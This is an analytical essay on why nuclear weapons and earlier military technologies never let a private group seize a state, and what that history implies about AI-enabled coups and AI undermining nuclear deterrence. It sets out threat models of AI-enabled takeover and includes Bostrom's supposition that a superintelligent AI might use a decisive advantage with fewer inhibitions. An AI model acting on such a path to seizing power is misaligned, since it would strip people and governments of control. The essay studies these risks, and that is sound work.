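# Historical military technologies and concentration of power: why nuclear weapons did not let a private group seize a state

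## The claim that no private group has used a new weapon to take over a country

New military technologies have often changed which states could defeat which others. Siege cannon brought down castle walls, steam gunboats carried European troops up the rivers of Asia and Africa, and the atomic bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city. Such weapons also affect power within a country, because a government's control depends partly on whether its opponents can get equally good arms. In the 2020s, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) asked whether a small group outside government could develop a powerful new technology and use it to take over a state.

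Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, discussed historical precedents in April 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He said that new military technologies had sometimes given one group a massive advantage, and named the nuclear bomb as an example. He added that no private group had developed a new technology and used it to seize power over a country, "that I'm aware of". Davidson was describing a future in which an AI company secretly builds an army of drones, and he was conceding that nothing like it had happened before. He was speaking only of cases he knew about, and had not necessarily searched for every possible one.

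### Davidson's three examples

Earlier in the same 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson gave three examples of technology conferring power: the English longbow at the Battle of Agincourt, the industrial strength behind the British Empire, and the atomic bomb. He concluded that new military technologies typically let small groups overpower larger ones. That conclusion is fair if "group" can include a state. In all three cases, a state had the advantage and used it mainly against people outside its borders.

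On 25 October 1415, an English army under King Henry V defeated a larger French one at Agincourt, in northern France. About four in five of the English soldiers were archers with wooden bows roughly six feet long. The ground helped them, because French men-at-arms in plate armour had to cross a narrow, rain-soaked field and arrived tired and packed so closely that many could hardly swing a weapon. Davidson called the English force tiny, but the historian Anne Curry, in *Agincourt*, puts it at around 8,500 men and rejects the idea that it was hopelessly outnumbered. Nearly 12,000 men had crossed the Channel that August, the largest English army to go to France in 70 years.

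Henry raised that army through the royal government. The National Archives' *A victorious army in the making* describes the contracts, called indentures of war, in which earls, knights and esquires promised the king a stated number of men-at-arms and archers. Parliament had voted a double tax towards the war. The captains recruited their own companies, so the army had a private element, but they served for the king's pay and to pursue his claim to the French throne. The longbow was not new by then, since English archers had used it to great effect at Crécy in 1346. It helped England win battles for some 80 years, but its value faded after 1429, when French horsemen rode down the archers at Patay before they could prepare their ground, and England eventually lost the war.

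The British case is larger and slower. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that Britain had built its empire largely on the Industrial Revolution, and he cited an analysis by the researcher Carl Shulman in which the British share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Industry cannot explain all of that rise, because the starting date is more than two centuries before the first factories. Britain's industrial lead was still real, but thousands of competing firms shared it, and none of them could have withheld it from the rest. No ironmaster or shipbuilder used the new machines to overthrow the government in London. The fleets and regiments that used Britain's output to conquer territory mostly answered to that government. The main exception was the East India Company, a trading company that kept its own army.

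The atomic bomb is the strongest of the three examples because, for a time, only one country had it. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949. Davidson said the bomb gave a decisive advantage in the Second World War. That can apply only to the last days of the Pacific war, since Germany had surrendered in May. The American government owned the weapons, and American airmen dropped them on a foreign state.

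### What a fission bomb does, and why its material is scarce

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of very heavy atoms. When a nucleus of certain forms of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, particles that can split other nuclei. With enough of this material, the splitting multiplies and within about a millionth of a second releases an enormous amount of energy as blast, heat and radiation. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

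The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material, not learning the basic idea. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and physicists everywhere were reading about it within weeks. But less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. A separation plant has to exploit a difference in mass of little more than 1% and repeat the process many times. Plutonium, the other possible material, hardly exists in nature. A producer must make it in a nuclear reactor and then extract it from spent fuel so radioactive that workers can handle it only from behind heavy shielding.

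Either path requires a steady supply of uranium, large and unusual industrial facilities, and skilled workers willing to run them for years. A government can order and pay for all this, but a conspiracy would find it hard to acquire or hide.

### Terms, and three different contests

Whether Davidson's claim holds depends on how broadly its terms are defined. A private group means people acting without state office or state command, such as a company, a sect or a band of adventurers. Soldiers and officials who rebel do not count, because the state gave them the rank, weapons and subordinates they use against it. Seizing a state means taking control of a country's government and armed forces illegitimately and holding it long enough to rule. Murdering a president, wrecking a capital or bribing a legislature does not meet that standard. A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state,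 usually officers, to remove its rulers.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on all opponents in the relevant contest. The contest has to be specified because the same technology can be decisive in one and not in another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes this distinction for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A state that built such a system first might be able to halt every rival programme by force. It might then fall to a "snap coup" at home, because whoever controlled the system could subvert the state's political and military authority.

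Davidson's claim concerns only contests between a private group and a state, where the group starts without an army and faces a state that has one. It does not cover wars between states, which better weapons can plainly decide, or military coups, in which both sides draw on the same arsenal.

The longbow shows how a weapon could plausibly help a state against foreign enemies while threatening it at home. It outclassed the crossbow for over a century, yet France and Scotland kept to the crossbow. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, argue that their rulers feared rebellion. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who relied on it had to train large numbers of subjects to shoot. An ambitious noble could then lead those subjects in revolt. On their account, only England was stable enough for its kings to accept this risk, while French and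 Scottish kings chose a worse weapon against foreigners to be safer from their own nobles. The three kingdoms differed in many ways besides stability, so the comparison cannot prove the theory.

The nobles in that story fit the definition of a private group poorly, since a great lord usually held land, followers and often office from the crown. The longbow is still a useful contrast with the atomic bomb, because a king who adopted it armed thousands of his subjects, while a government that builds atomic bombs arms nobody outside its own service. Producing the fissile material also takes so much effort that almost nobody else can build a bomb.

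### Three routes to power

Davidson distinguishes three ways a small group could take over a country. The first is a military coup, in which the plotters illegitimately take control of existing armed forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson has put the number of attempts in the second half of the twentieth century at about 400, so roughly half succeeded. Few of these coups took place in mature democracies.

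The second route starts with an election. A leader wins office, often with broad support from voters tired of the existing system, and then removes the checks on executive power by packing the courts, pressuring the media and changing the electoral rules. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for some 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. Political scientists call this process autocratisation or backsliding. Its end point is sometimes called an executive coup, but Davidson said in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that it can be hard to identify when the old legal order ended.

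In the third route, which Davidson calls self-built hard power, a private group creates its own armed force and industrial base and uses them to overthrow the government. It is the only one of the three routes in which the group starts with no share of the state's power, and it has the least historical precedent. On 80,000 Hours, Davidson offered the longbow, British industry and the atomic bomb as analogues, but acknowledged that it would be new for the whole process to happen quickly and within one country, with the new technology used against the government in power.

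When the AXRP interviewer asked Davidson for closer precedents, he had few. American companies have occasionally been involved in coups in much poorer countries, and he mentioned the fruit company associated with the term "banana republic", which arranged a military coup that suited its interests. Local soldiers supplied the force, so the case belongs with military coups. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to take power, and he gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains these soldiers, who in a country like the United States are strongly committed to the rule of law. Armed forces also buy from several suppliers, who would all have to conspire. He could not think of a successful mercenary coup either. He and the interviewer discussed Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary company, who sent his men towards Moscow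 in 2023 and called them back before they arrived.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about AI on the strength of this history can be set out as follows.

1. Some new weapons have given their holders a decisive advantage.
2. No private group has turned a new weapon into rule over a country.
3. Certain conditions explain why not. Candidates include the cost of the weapons, state ownership of them, the number of people needed to make and use them, and the difficulty of raising a private army unnoticed.
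4. Advanced AI will weaken or remove some of those conditions.

If all four are true, the lack of past cases is less reassuring about AI than it would be about a new weapon similar to earlier ones.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical. The first is easy to overstate. The longbow never allowed England to impose its will on France permanently, and of Davidson's examples only the bomb comes close to meeting the definition. The second is a universal negative, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The obvious candidates are the Spanish conquistadors and the East India Company, but whether either counts depends on what "private" and "new weapon" mean.

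Another difficulty with premise 2 is that a record of no successes is strong evidence only if many private groups have held a decisive new weapon and failed to rule with it. No private group is known to have possessed a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear case can show why such groups never got the bomb, but it provides no direct evidence of what one could have done with it.

Premise 3 is also about the past, but it is a judgement about causes, which can rarely be isolated in history. In 1945 the bomb was expensive, secret, owned by a government and dependent on a huge workforce, and no one can remove one of these conditions to see what would have happened without it.

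Premise 4 is a forecast. Forethought reasons that even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey, and that anyone who tried to build a private army would be noticed and stopped long before it could challenge a national one. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people, and it could design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human involvement. Forethought states that this requires capabilities far beyond those of AI systems in early 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly forecasts that, in the extreme, almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. Davidson is more guarded about companies. On AXRP, he described a corporate coup as the more speculative possibility because it lacks the historical precedent that other coups have.

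Whether this history applies to AI therefore depends largely on why private groups didn't take over countries in the past. If they never gained power from nuclear weapons mainly because governments owned all the weapons, AI already differs, since private companies develop the most capable systems. If the main reason was that nobody can run a country without the cooperation of a great many people, whatever weapon they hold, then private ownership of a powerful technology would not be enough unless AI replaced most of those people.

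## What the nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 gave the United States, and what it did not

During its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, the United States neither stopped the Soviet Union from building one nor loosened Soviet control of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union was its main opponent, with the largest army in Europe and control of much of the eastern half of the continent, so a decisive advantage should have shown in dealings with Moscow. Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs.

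### The arsenal

American officials kept the size of the stockpile so secret that most of the people planning to use it did not know the number. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme that January, told President Harry Truman that the stockpile was very small and that no weapons were assembled. Truman was visibly shocked. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 13 weapons for that year.

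Some published counts are higher. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, Gartner's table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, lists more than twice as many bombs for 1947.

| Year | Weapons (official count) | Combined yield in megatons | Weapons (higher count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
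| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official series is the safer one to use because the U.S. Department of Energy compiled it from the government's own records, although the department warned that it might revise the figures. The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still referred readers to the 1993 release for the years before 1962. On either count, more than half of the 1949 stockpile was added in the last year of the monopoly. The 170 bombs together had less than a third of the explosive power of one hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954.

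The number of bombs was small partly because nobody had pushed hard to increase it. Demobilisation disrupted the programme after the war, and its managers saw little point in building more copies of the Nagasaki bomb, which they already considered obsolete. That bomb was also hard to aim. At Bikini Atoll in July 1946, an aircrew that had practised for months dropped one at a battleship painted bright red and missed by nearly half a mile in clear weather. The ship stayed afloat.

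Bombers and trained people were as scarce as bombs. Only specially modified B-29s could carry the weapon. Jacob Battle, in an account of the early years of Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs, counts 22 such aircraft in 1947 and says the command had no access to the weapons or their assembly. In January 1948 it had six aircrews trained for atomic missions. An assembly team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb, and when the Berlin crisis began that March, the only team was in the Pacific, preparing for a test. Training another took six months. Officials estimated that the first bomb would take five days to reach the bomber group in New Mexico, and they doubted they could assemble 20 in a month. A new design soon cut assembly time to less than a day, and by January 1949 the air force had more than 120 modified bombers.

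### What the planners expected

For most of the monopoly, the United States could not have delivered a sudden, overwhelming nuclear attack, and its own planners did not always know this. In January 1946 a planning staff proposed to devastate 20 Soviet urban areas with 196 atomic bombs, when the country had at most nine.

In later plans, American officers were more realistic about the bombs and more pessimistic about the war. In Pincher, drafted in 1946, they expected 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from allied states to face 17 Western ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted Halfmoon in 1948. Under that plan, Western armies would fall back to the Rhine and then leave the continent from French and Italian ports, and atomic bombing would begin on about the fifteenth day. Trojan, an update of early 1949, was the first plan with a detailed list of targets.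 It assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities and industrial centres, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad.

None of these officers thought that the bombs would end the war. Throughout the monopoly they planned for something like the Second World War, but with atomic bombs used early. They assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first, that the fighting would last three years or more, and that armies and navies would have to finish it.

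### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs how much the planned atomic attack would accomplish. Two officers from each service studied the question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. They completed *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), usually called the Harmon Report, on 12 May 1949.

The officers assumed, in the bombers' favour, that every bomb in the plan would reach its target. Another study was examining whether the aircraft could get through. The officers estimated the effects of striking all 70 target areas in about 30 days, using intelligence on factories, stockpiles and power stations. To estimate the effect on morale, they read widely on the Soviet population and interviewed people who knew the country.

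They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, with oil refining hit hardest, and that the Soviet Union could repair the damage unless further attacks followed. Of the 28 million people living in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would become casualties. Even so, the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or seriously weaken the Soviet leaders' control over their people. Most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would be more willing to fight.

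Harmon and colleagues judged that the planned atomic bombing would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the army would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short. They still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort. They thought that using it early would greatly reduce Allied casualties, and they recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible.

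The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed. They noted that damage to oil and some other targets would be much heavier than the average, and they treated the conclusions about morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle. That caution is fair, since no one had ever bombed a country with atomic weapons on this scale. But the physical damage could easily have been lighter than estimated, because many bombers would have been shot down or lost on the way.

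Japan is the only country to have surrendered after an atomic attack, and historians disagree about how far the bombs caused the surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later, and the second bomb hit Nagasaki on the 9th, hours after Soviet troops entered Manchuria. Japan announced its surrender on the 15th. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank attribute it mainly to the bombs, which shocked the emperor and gave the army a way to give up without admitting defeat on the battlefield. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would mediate a better peace. The events came too close together to separate their effects cleanly. By then Japan had also lost its navy and most of its merchant shipping, and American bombers had burned dozens of its cities,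 so it was in much worse condition than the Soviet Union was in 1949.

### What Washington tried to obtain

The United States could have benefited from the monopoly without fighting a war by using the bomb for compellence, which means making an opponent do something by threatening it. Deterrence, by contrast, stops an opponent from acting. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, hoped for something like compellence when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945. Byrnes wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. He made no explicit atomic threat, but Molotov understood the point and joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket. The conference ended without an agreement. In December, Byrnes settled for a few ministers from outside the communist bloc in each country, which changed little. By the end of February 1948, communists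 had also taken control of Czechoslovakia.

David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Joseph Stalin harder to deal with. Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb to frighten him into concessions, so he took care not to look frightened. Within weeks of Hiroshima, he also ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb.

The United States then offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system was working. The Soviet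 Union proposed that a ban and the destruction of existing bombs come first. Either sequence would have left one side vulnerable while it waited for the other to comply. The commission considering the plan endorsed it in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent, which Stalin never gave.

The United States had some successes during the monopoly. Soviet troops left northern Iran in the spring of 1946 after American protests. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and the Iranian government had meanwhile promised Moscow an oil concession. That August, Yugoslavia released the crew and passengers of an American transport aircraft within days of a 48-hour ultimatum. It is not clear in either case that the bomb, rather than American power in general,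 caused the outcome.

The clearest test of the monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to Berlin's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The monopoly did not deter this direct challenge to American troops. Truman sent B-29s to Britain in July, and newspapers around the world took them for atomic bombers. But the planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs, and Truman refused to let the air force take the bombs out of civilian hands. The first atomic-capable unit reached Britain a year later, after the crisis was over. An airlift of more than two million tons of coal, food and other supplies kept West Berlin going, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

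The B-29s may still have mattered. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but didn't try to shoot them down, and Stalin may have feared where that would lead. In March 1949 Winston Churchill made the much stronger claim that only the American bomb had kept the Soviet Union from taking over the rest of Europe. Nobody can prove or disprove this without knowing what Stalin would have done otherwise, and there is little evidence that he planned to invade. The monopoly did have a real defensive benefit, since it let the United States promise to defend Western Europe while sending most of its wartime army home.

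### The case for an ultimatum

Some people thought Washington was wasting a chance that would not return. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb programme, wrote that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside a firm alliance build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it could build any. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the government on nuclear weapons, also favoured striking early.

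The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, gave the most careful version of the argument. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have bombs, that two hostile nuclear powers would sooner or later fight, and that such a war might end civilisation. He thought only a world authority with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent it, so the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept one while they still had the advantage, even at the risk of war. Russell hoped Stalin would give in, but in a letter of May 1948 he wrote that a war would be worth fighting even though the Red Army might overrun Western Europe.

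Russell mostly argued for making the Soviet Union an offer and threatening a strike if it refused. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) leaves out this important condition when it describes him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes to thwart the rise of the Soviet Union. The practical objections to a preventive war still apply to Russell's plan, because such a threat works only if its maker is prepared to carry it out.

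The objections to preventive war were serious. The United States had too few bombs until the last year of the monopoly, and it knew little about where the Soviet atomic sites were. It would probably have lost Europe, which it was trying to protect. American intelligence analysts also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, and thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. Most American leaders also found preventive war repugnant. NSC 68, a secret review of national strategy written in 1950, rejected it on moral grounds and because atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, as Harmon had also concluded. That year, the air force suspended the commandant of the Air War College after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

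Russell's central forecast has so far been wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them by the 1960s and never fought a full-scale war with each other. Defenders of Russell can reply that the two countries came close, most obviously over Cuba in 1962, and that accepting the risk could have been a mistake even though no such war followed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether anyone with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to allow complete domination of the world, would use it. He suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage during its nuclear monopoly and for a while afterwards, or at least could have acquired one. In his view, it could have built up its arsenal at full speed and then threatened, or carried out, strikes on any country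 that began a nuclear programme. Alternatively, it could have bargained for a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan was a weaker version of this second option.

Bostrom suggested several reasons why a state might hold back. People are often unwilling to risk everything, even when the odds are good, and they follow moral rules that forbid some acts that would benefit them. They may not realise how strong their position is, and a government has to keep its officials and supporters united. He thought a superintelligent AI might have fewer of these inhibitions.

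The stockpile figures support the cautious half of Bostrom's claim. In 1947, with 13 unassembled bombs, the United States could not have imposed its will on the Soviet Union, whatever its leaders wanted. It might have been able to within a few years if it had made this its goal from 1945. Its lead in weapons was larger after the monopoly ended. By the official count it had 1,169 in 1953, when the Soviet Union probably had little more than a hundred. Even then, an attack would have had to achieve what Harmon's committee thought bombing could not, unless a much bigger attack could have destroyed the Soviet state outright. Killing that many people would not in itself have let the United States govern the survivors.

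### Whether nuclear weapons help states get their way

The monopoly is a single case, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many cases. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. After adjusting for factors such as conventional military strength, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective. They argue that a nuclear bomb is a poor tool for taking what a challenger usually wants, such as territory, and that using one over anything less than survival would do the challenger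 so much harm that the target doubts the threat.

Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He split the 20 such crises between 1945 and 2001 into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair from both sides, for 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic aims in about 54% of cases, and the one with fewer in about 15%. In Kroenig's theory, a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest in taking risks. The state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a slightly higher risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first.

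Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a target gave in to a particular demand. Kroenig asked who came out of a crisis satisfied, and a state can do that by defending what it already has, which is closer to deterrence. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States succeeded by restoring the situation of a few months earlier. The studies also use different comparison groups, and only Sechser and Fuhrmann's includes nuclear states facing states without nuclear weapons, the situation most like 1945–1949.

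Neither set of figures easily supports a causal claim. Governments choose when to make threats, so if nuclear states get the easy concessions without asking, only their hardest demands will show up in the data, and their success rate will understate their influence. Kroenig's sample is also small, and several of his 52 observations come from the same crisis, so they are not independent. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected to this in a later exchange and argued that some of the "victories" had little to do with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is more relevant to the narrower question of using a nuclear advantage to extract something new from an unwilling opponent, and it fits the record in Eastern Europe and over the Baruch Plan.

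### Whether AI could restore a monopoly

A state that wanted the American position of 1945 today would face main rivals that already have nuclear weapons, as Truman did not. The larger powers have also spread and hidden their weapons so that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker, which is called a second-strike capability. Some writers think advanced AI could remove that capability.

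Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. In "subnuclear dominance", a state uses AI-built weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure, to overpower opponents who still have working nuclear forces. In a "strategic monopoly", it can also neutralise those forces, leaving its rivals at its mercy. They suggest that better sensors and analysis could locate submarines or road-mobile missile launchers, and that a much better missile defence could stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

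They expect states to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres, so they do not conclude that the first state to build it will simply win. They think fear of such sabotage already restrains the major powers. Like Groves and Russell, they argue that the danger of a rival's future monopoly justifies threats in the present, but they want to keep anyone from getting the monopoly.

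Such a policy depends on noticing the dangerous moment. Writers at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, point out that in 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. A superintelligent system would leave no comparable trace when someone first switched it on.

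Other scholars doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that superintelligence would locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reply that nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple devices, that an attacker cannot hack them directly because they are not on a network, and that seawater limits how far any usable signal from a submarine can travel, however capable the listening system. They allow that the systems for sending launch orders may be more vulnerable.

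The defender would also have time to react. A government that feared losing its deterrent could give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically if its leaders are killed. Goldstein and Salib consider such measures extremely dangerous because they raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. But a state might adopt them anyway, and an attacker would have to allow for that. AI could also help with concealment. The Modern War Institute article describes how large numbers of underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, so that a better search would produce more false targets. According to the article, any lead in this contest is likely to be short and hard to measure.

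Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar view in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. An attacker would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers and buried silos almost simultaneously, and with near-perfect success. Its leaders could never rehearse the whole operation, so they would have to trust a system that had not been tested in real conditions. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry more about the fear of such an attack, which could push nuclear states to build more weapons and put them on higher alert.

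These arguments do not show that AI could never do it. Most of them assume current physics and defenders who keep up, and a large enough gap in capability might overcome the defenders, if not the physics. But an attacker today would have to succeed much more completely than one in 1949. Trojan's planners could lose many of their bombers and still carry out most of their plan. An attacker today who missed one American missile submarine would leave the United States with roughly 90 warheads, most of them several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

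## What it takes to seize a state, and why a bomb adds little

Disarming a nuclear rival would protect an attacker from retaliation, but it would not put the attacker in charge of the rival's country. Anyone who wants to take over a state needs its soldiers and officials to follow orders. Military coups are the best evidence of how people achieve this, because there are many successes and failures to compare. But coup leaders already hold rank in the state, so coups are better evidence of what a seizure requires than of how a private group would fare.

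### How often coups succeed

Many researchers now use the list of coup attempts that Powell and Thyne compiled in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count only attempts made in the open, and treat one as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Up to 2017 the list had 475 attempts, of which 235 succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total at more than 490 by July 2026. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and said substantial revisions would follow.

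Other researchers get similar results. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) compares six lists of coups covering most or all of the period since 1950. The lists record 409 to 530 attempts, with success rates of 40% to 51%. Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. Albrecht and colleagues exclude mutinies, in which soldiers rebel against their officers without trying to take power, and events led by people outside the military. They also require the plotters to hold power for ten days for a coup to count as successful, which is still far short of holding a country long enough to rule it.

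Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose when to act, and that they move once their prospects seem to justify the risk of hanging. Officers who thought their chances were poor mostly did not attempt a coup, so they do not appear in any of the lists. The success rate of about half therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept. It is a poor measure of how vulnerable governments are in general, and it does not mean that anyone who tries has an even chance.

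### Battles, elections and coordination

In one common view, a coup is a small battle whose outcome depends on secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill, and the stronger or more competent side wins. The best-known statement of this view is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968).

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues against this in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to the summary of his argument in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), both sides belong to the same country and want to govern it, so neither wants to ruin it in a civil war. Officers are reluctant to use all the force they have, and they usually surrender or flee when events turn against them. This helps explain why most coups involve few deaths. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*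 (Hale 2018) describes a case that fits the argument. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and seemed ready to capture the presidential complex, but the head of the armed forces and most of the army opposed him, and he backed down.

Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had lived through several coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had mattered little. They had thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and had chosen the side they expected to win. Their accounts conflict with the view that a coup is a violent election, in which officers back the side they think deserves to govern and the side with more support wins. A historian of Nazi Germany, for example, once told Orbach that the attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 was the country's last election, held only among the generals.

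Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Each officer wants to be on the winning side, which is the side that most other officers join, so he must guess what the others will do while knowing that they are guessing about him. Singh uses the phrase "making a fact" for creating the belief that the outcome is already settled.

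### An example with ten commanders

An example shows how beliefs alone can decide the result. Suppose a country has ten commanders with equally strong forces, and the side with at least six of them wins. All ten prefer the present government. A commander who stays loyal to a government that survives gets a payoff of 10. One who joins a successful coup keeps his post under leaders he likes less and gets 8. Anyone on the losing side goes to prison and gets 0.

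Let p be the probability, in one commander's opinion, that the coup will succeed. On average, joining is worth 8p to him and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p), so joining is better when p is above roughly 56%. He dislikes the plotters, but he will still join them if he thinks they are a little more likely to win than to lose.

The game has two stable outcomes. If each commander expects the other nine to stay loyal, he stays loyal too, and the government survives. If each expects the other nine to join the coup, he joins as well, because he would go to prison if he held out alone. Each commander then gets 8 instead of 10, but none can do better by changing sides on his own. The commanders have the same weapons and preferences in both cases, so which outcome occurs depends only on what they expect of each other.

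Suppose that three of the commanders start a coup. The other seven put its chances at 20%, so they are inclined to let it fail. The plotters then announce on national radio that eight commanders have joined them, and nobody contradicts this. If the announcement raises the seven commanders' estimate to 60%, all of them join, and the coup succeeds without any fighting. But if a loyal general goes on the air before they act, and their estimate falls to 50%, they stay loyal.

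A broadcast can achieve more than private messages to the same people, because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. In a coup, a commander who privately learns that the plotters are strong may still hesitate if he thinks his colleagues don't know.

Commanders may also differ in how much reassurance they need, so one officer's caution can decide how far a coup spreads. Suppose three of ten commanders are plotters, the fourth will join once three others have, the fifth once four have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Each commander who joins brings in the next, and eventually all ten have joined. But if the fourth commander waits for four others instead of three, nobody else joins and the coup stops at three.

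Tom Davidson used the same reasoning on AXRP to explain how a minority of an army can win. Two thirds of the soldiers may support the existing leader without each knowing that the others do. Once a new leader appears to be in control, asking around is dangerous, so these soldiers may never find out that they are the majority.

### How well the theory fits

The main statistical evidence for Singh's theory is that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often. According to Hale, Singh found that almost 70% of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors, lieutenant-colonels and colonels, and under 30% of those led by junior officers, sergeants and corporals. Albrecht and colleagues divided coup leaders by political position instead of rank. They found a success rate of 76.4% for officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as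 defence ministers and members of a ruling junta, and 29% for the rest.

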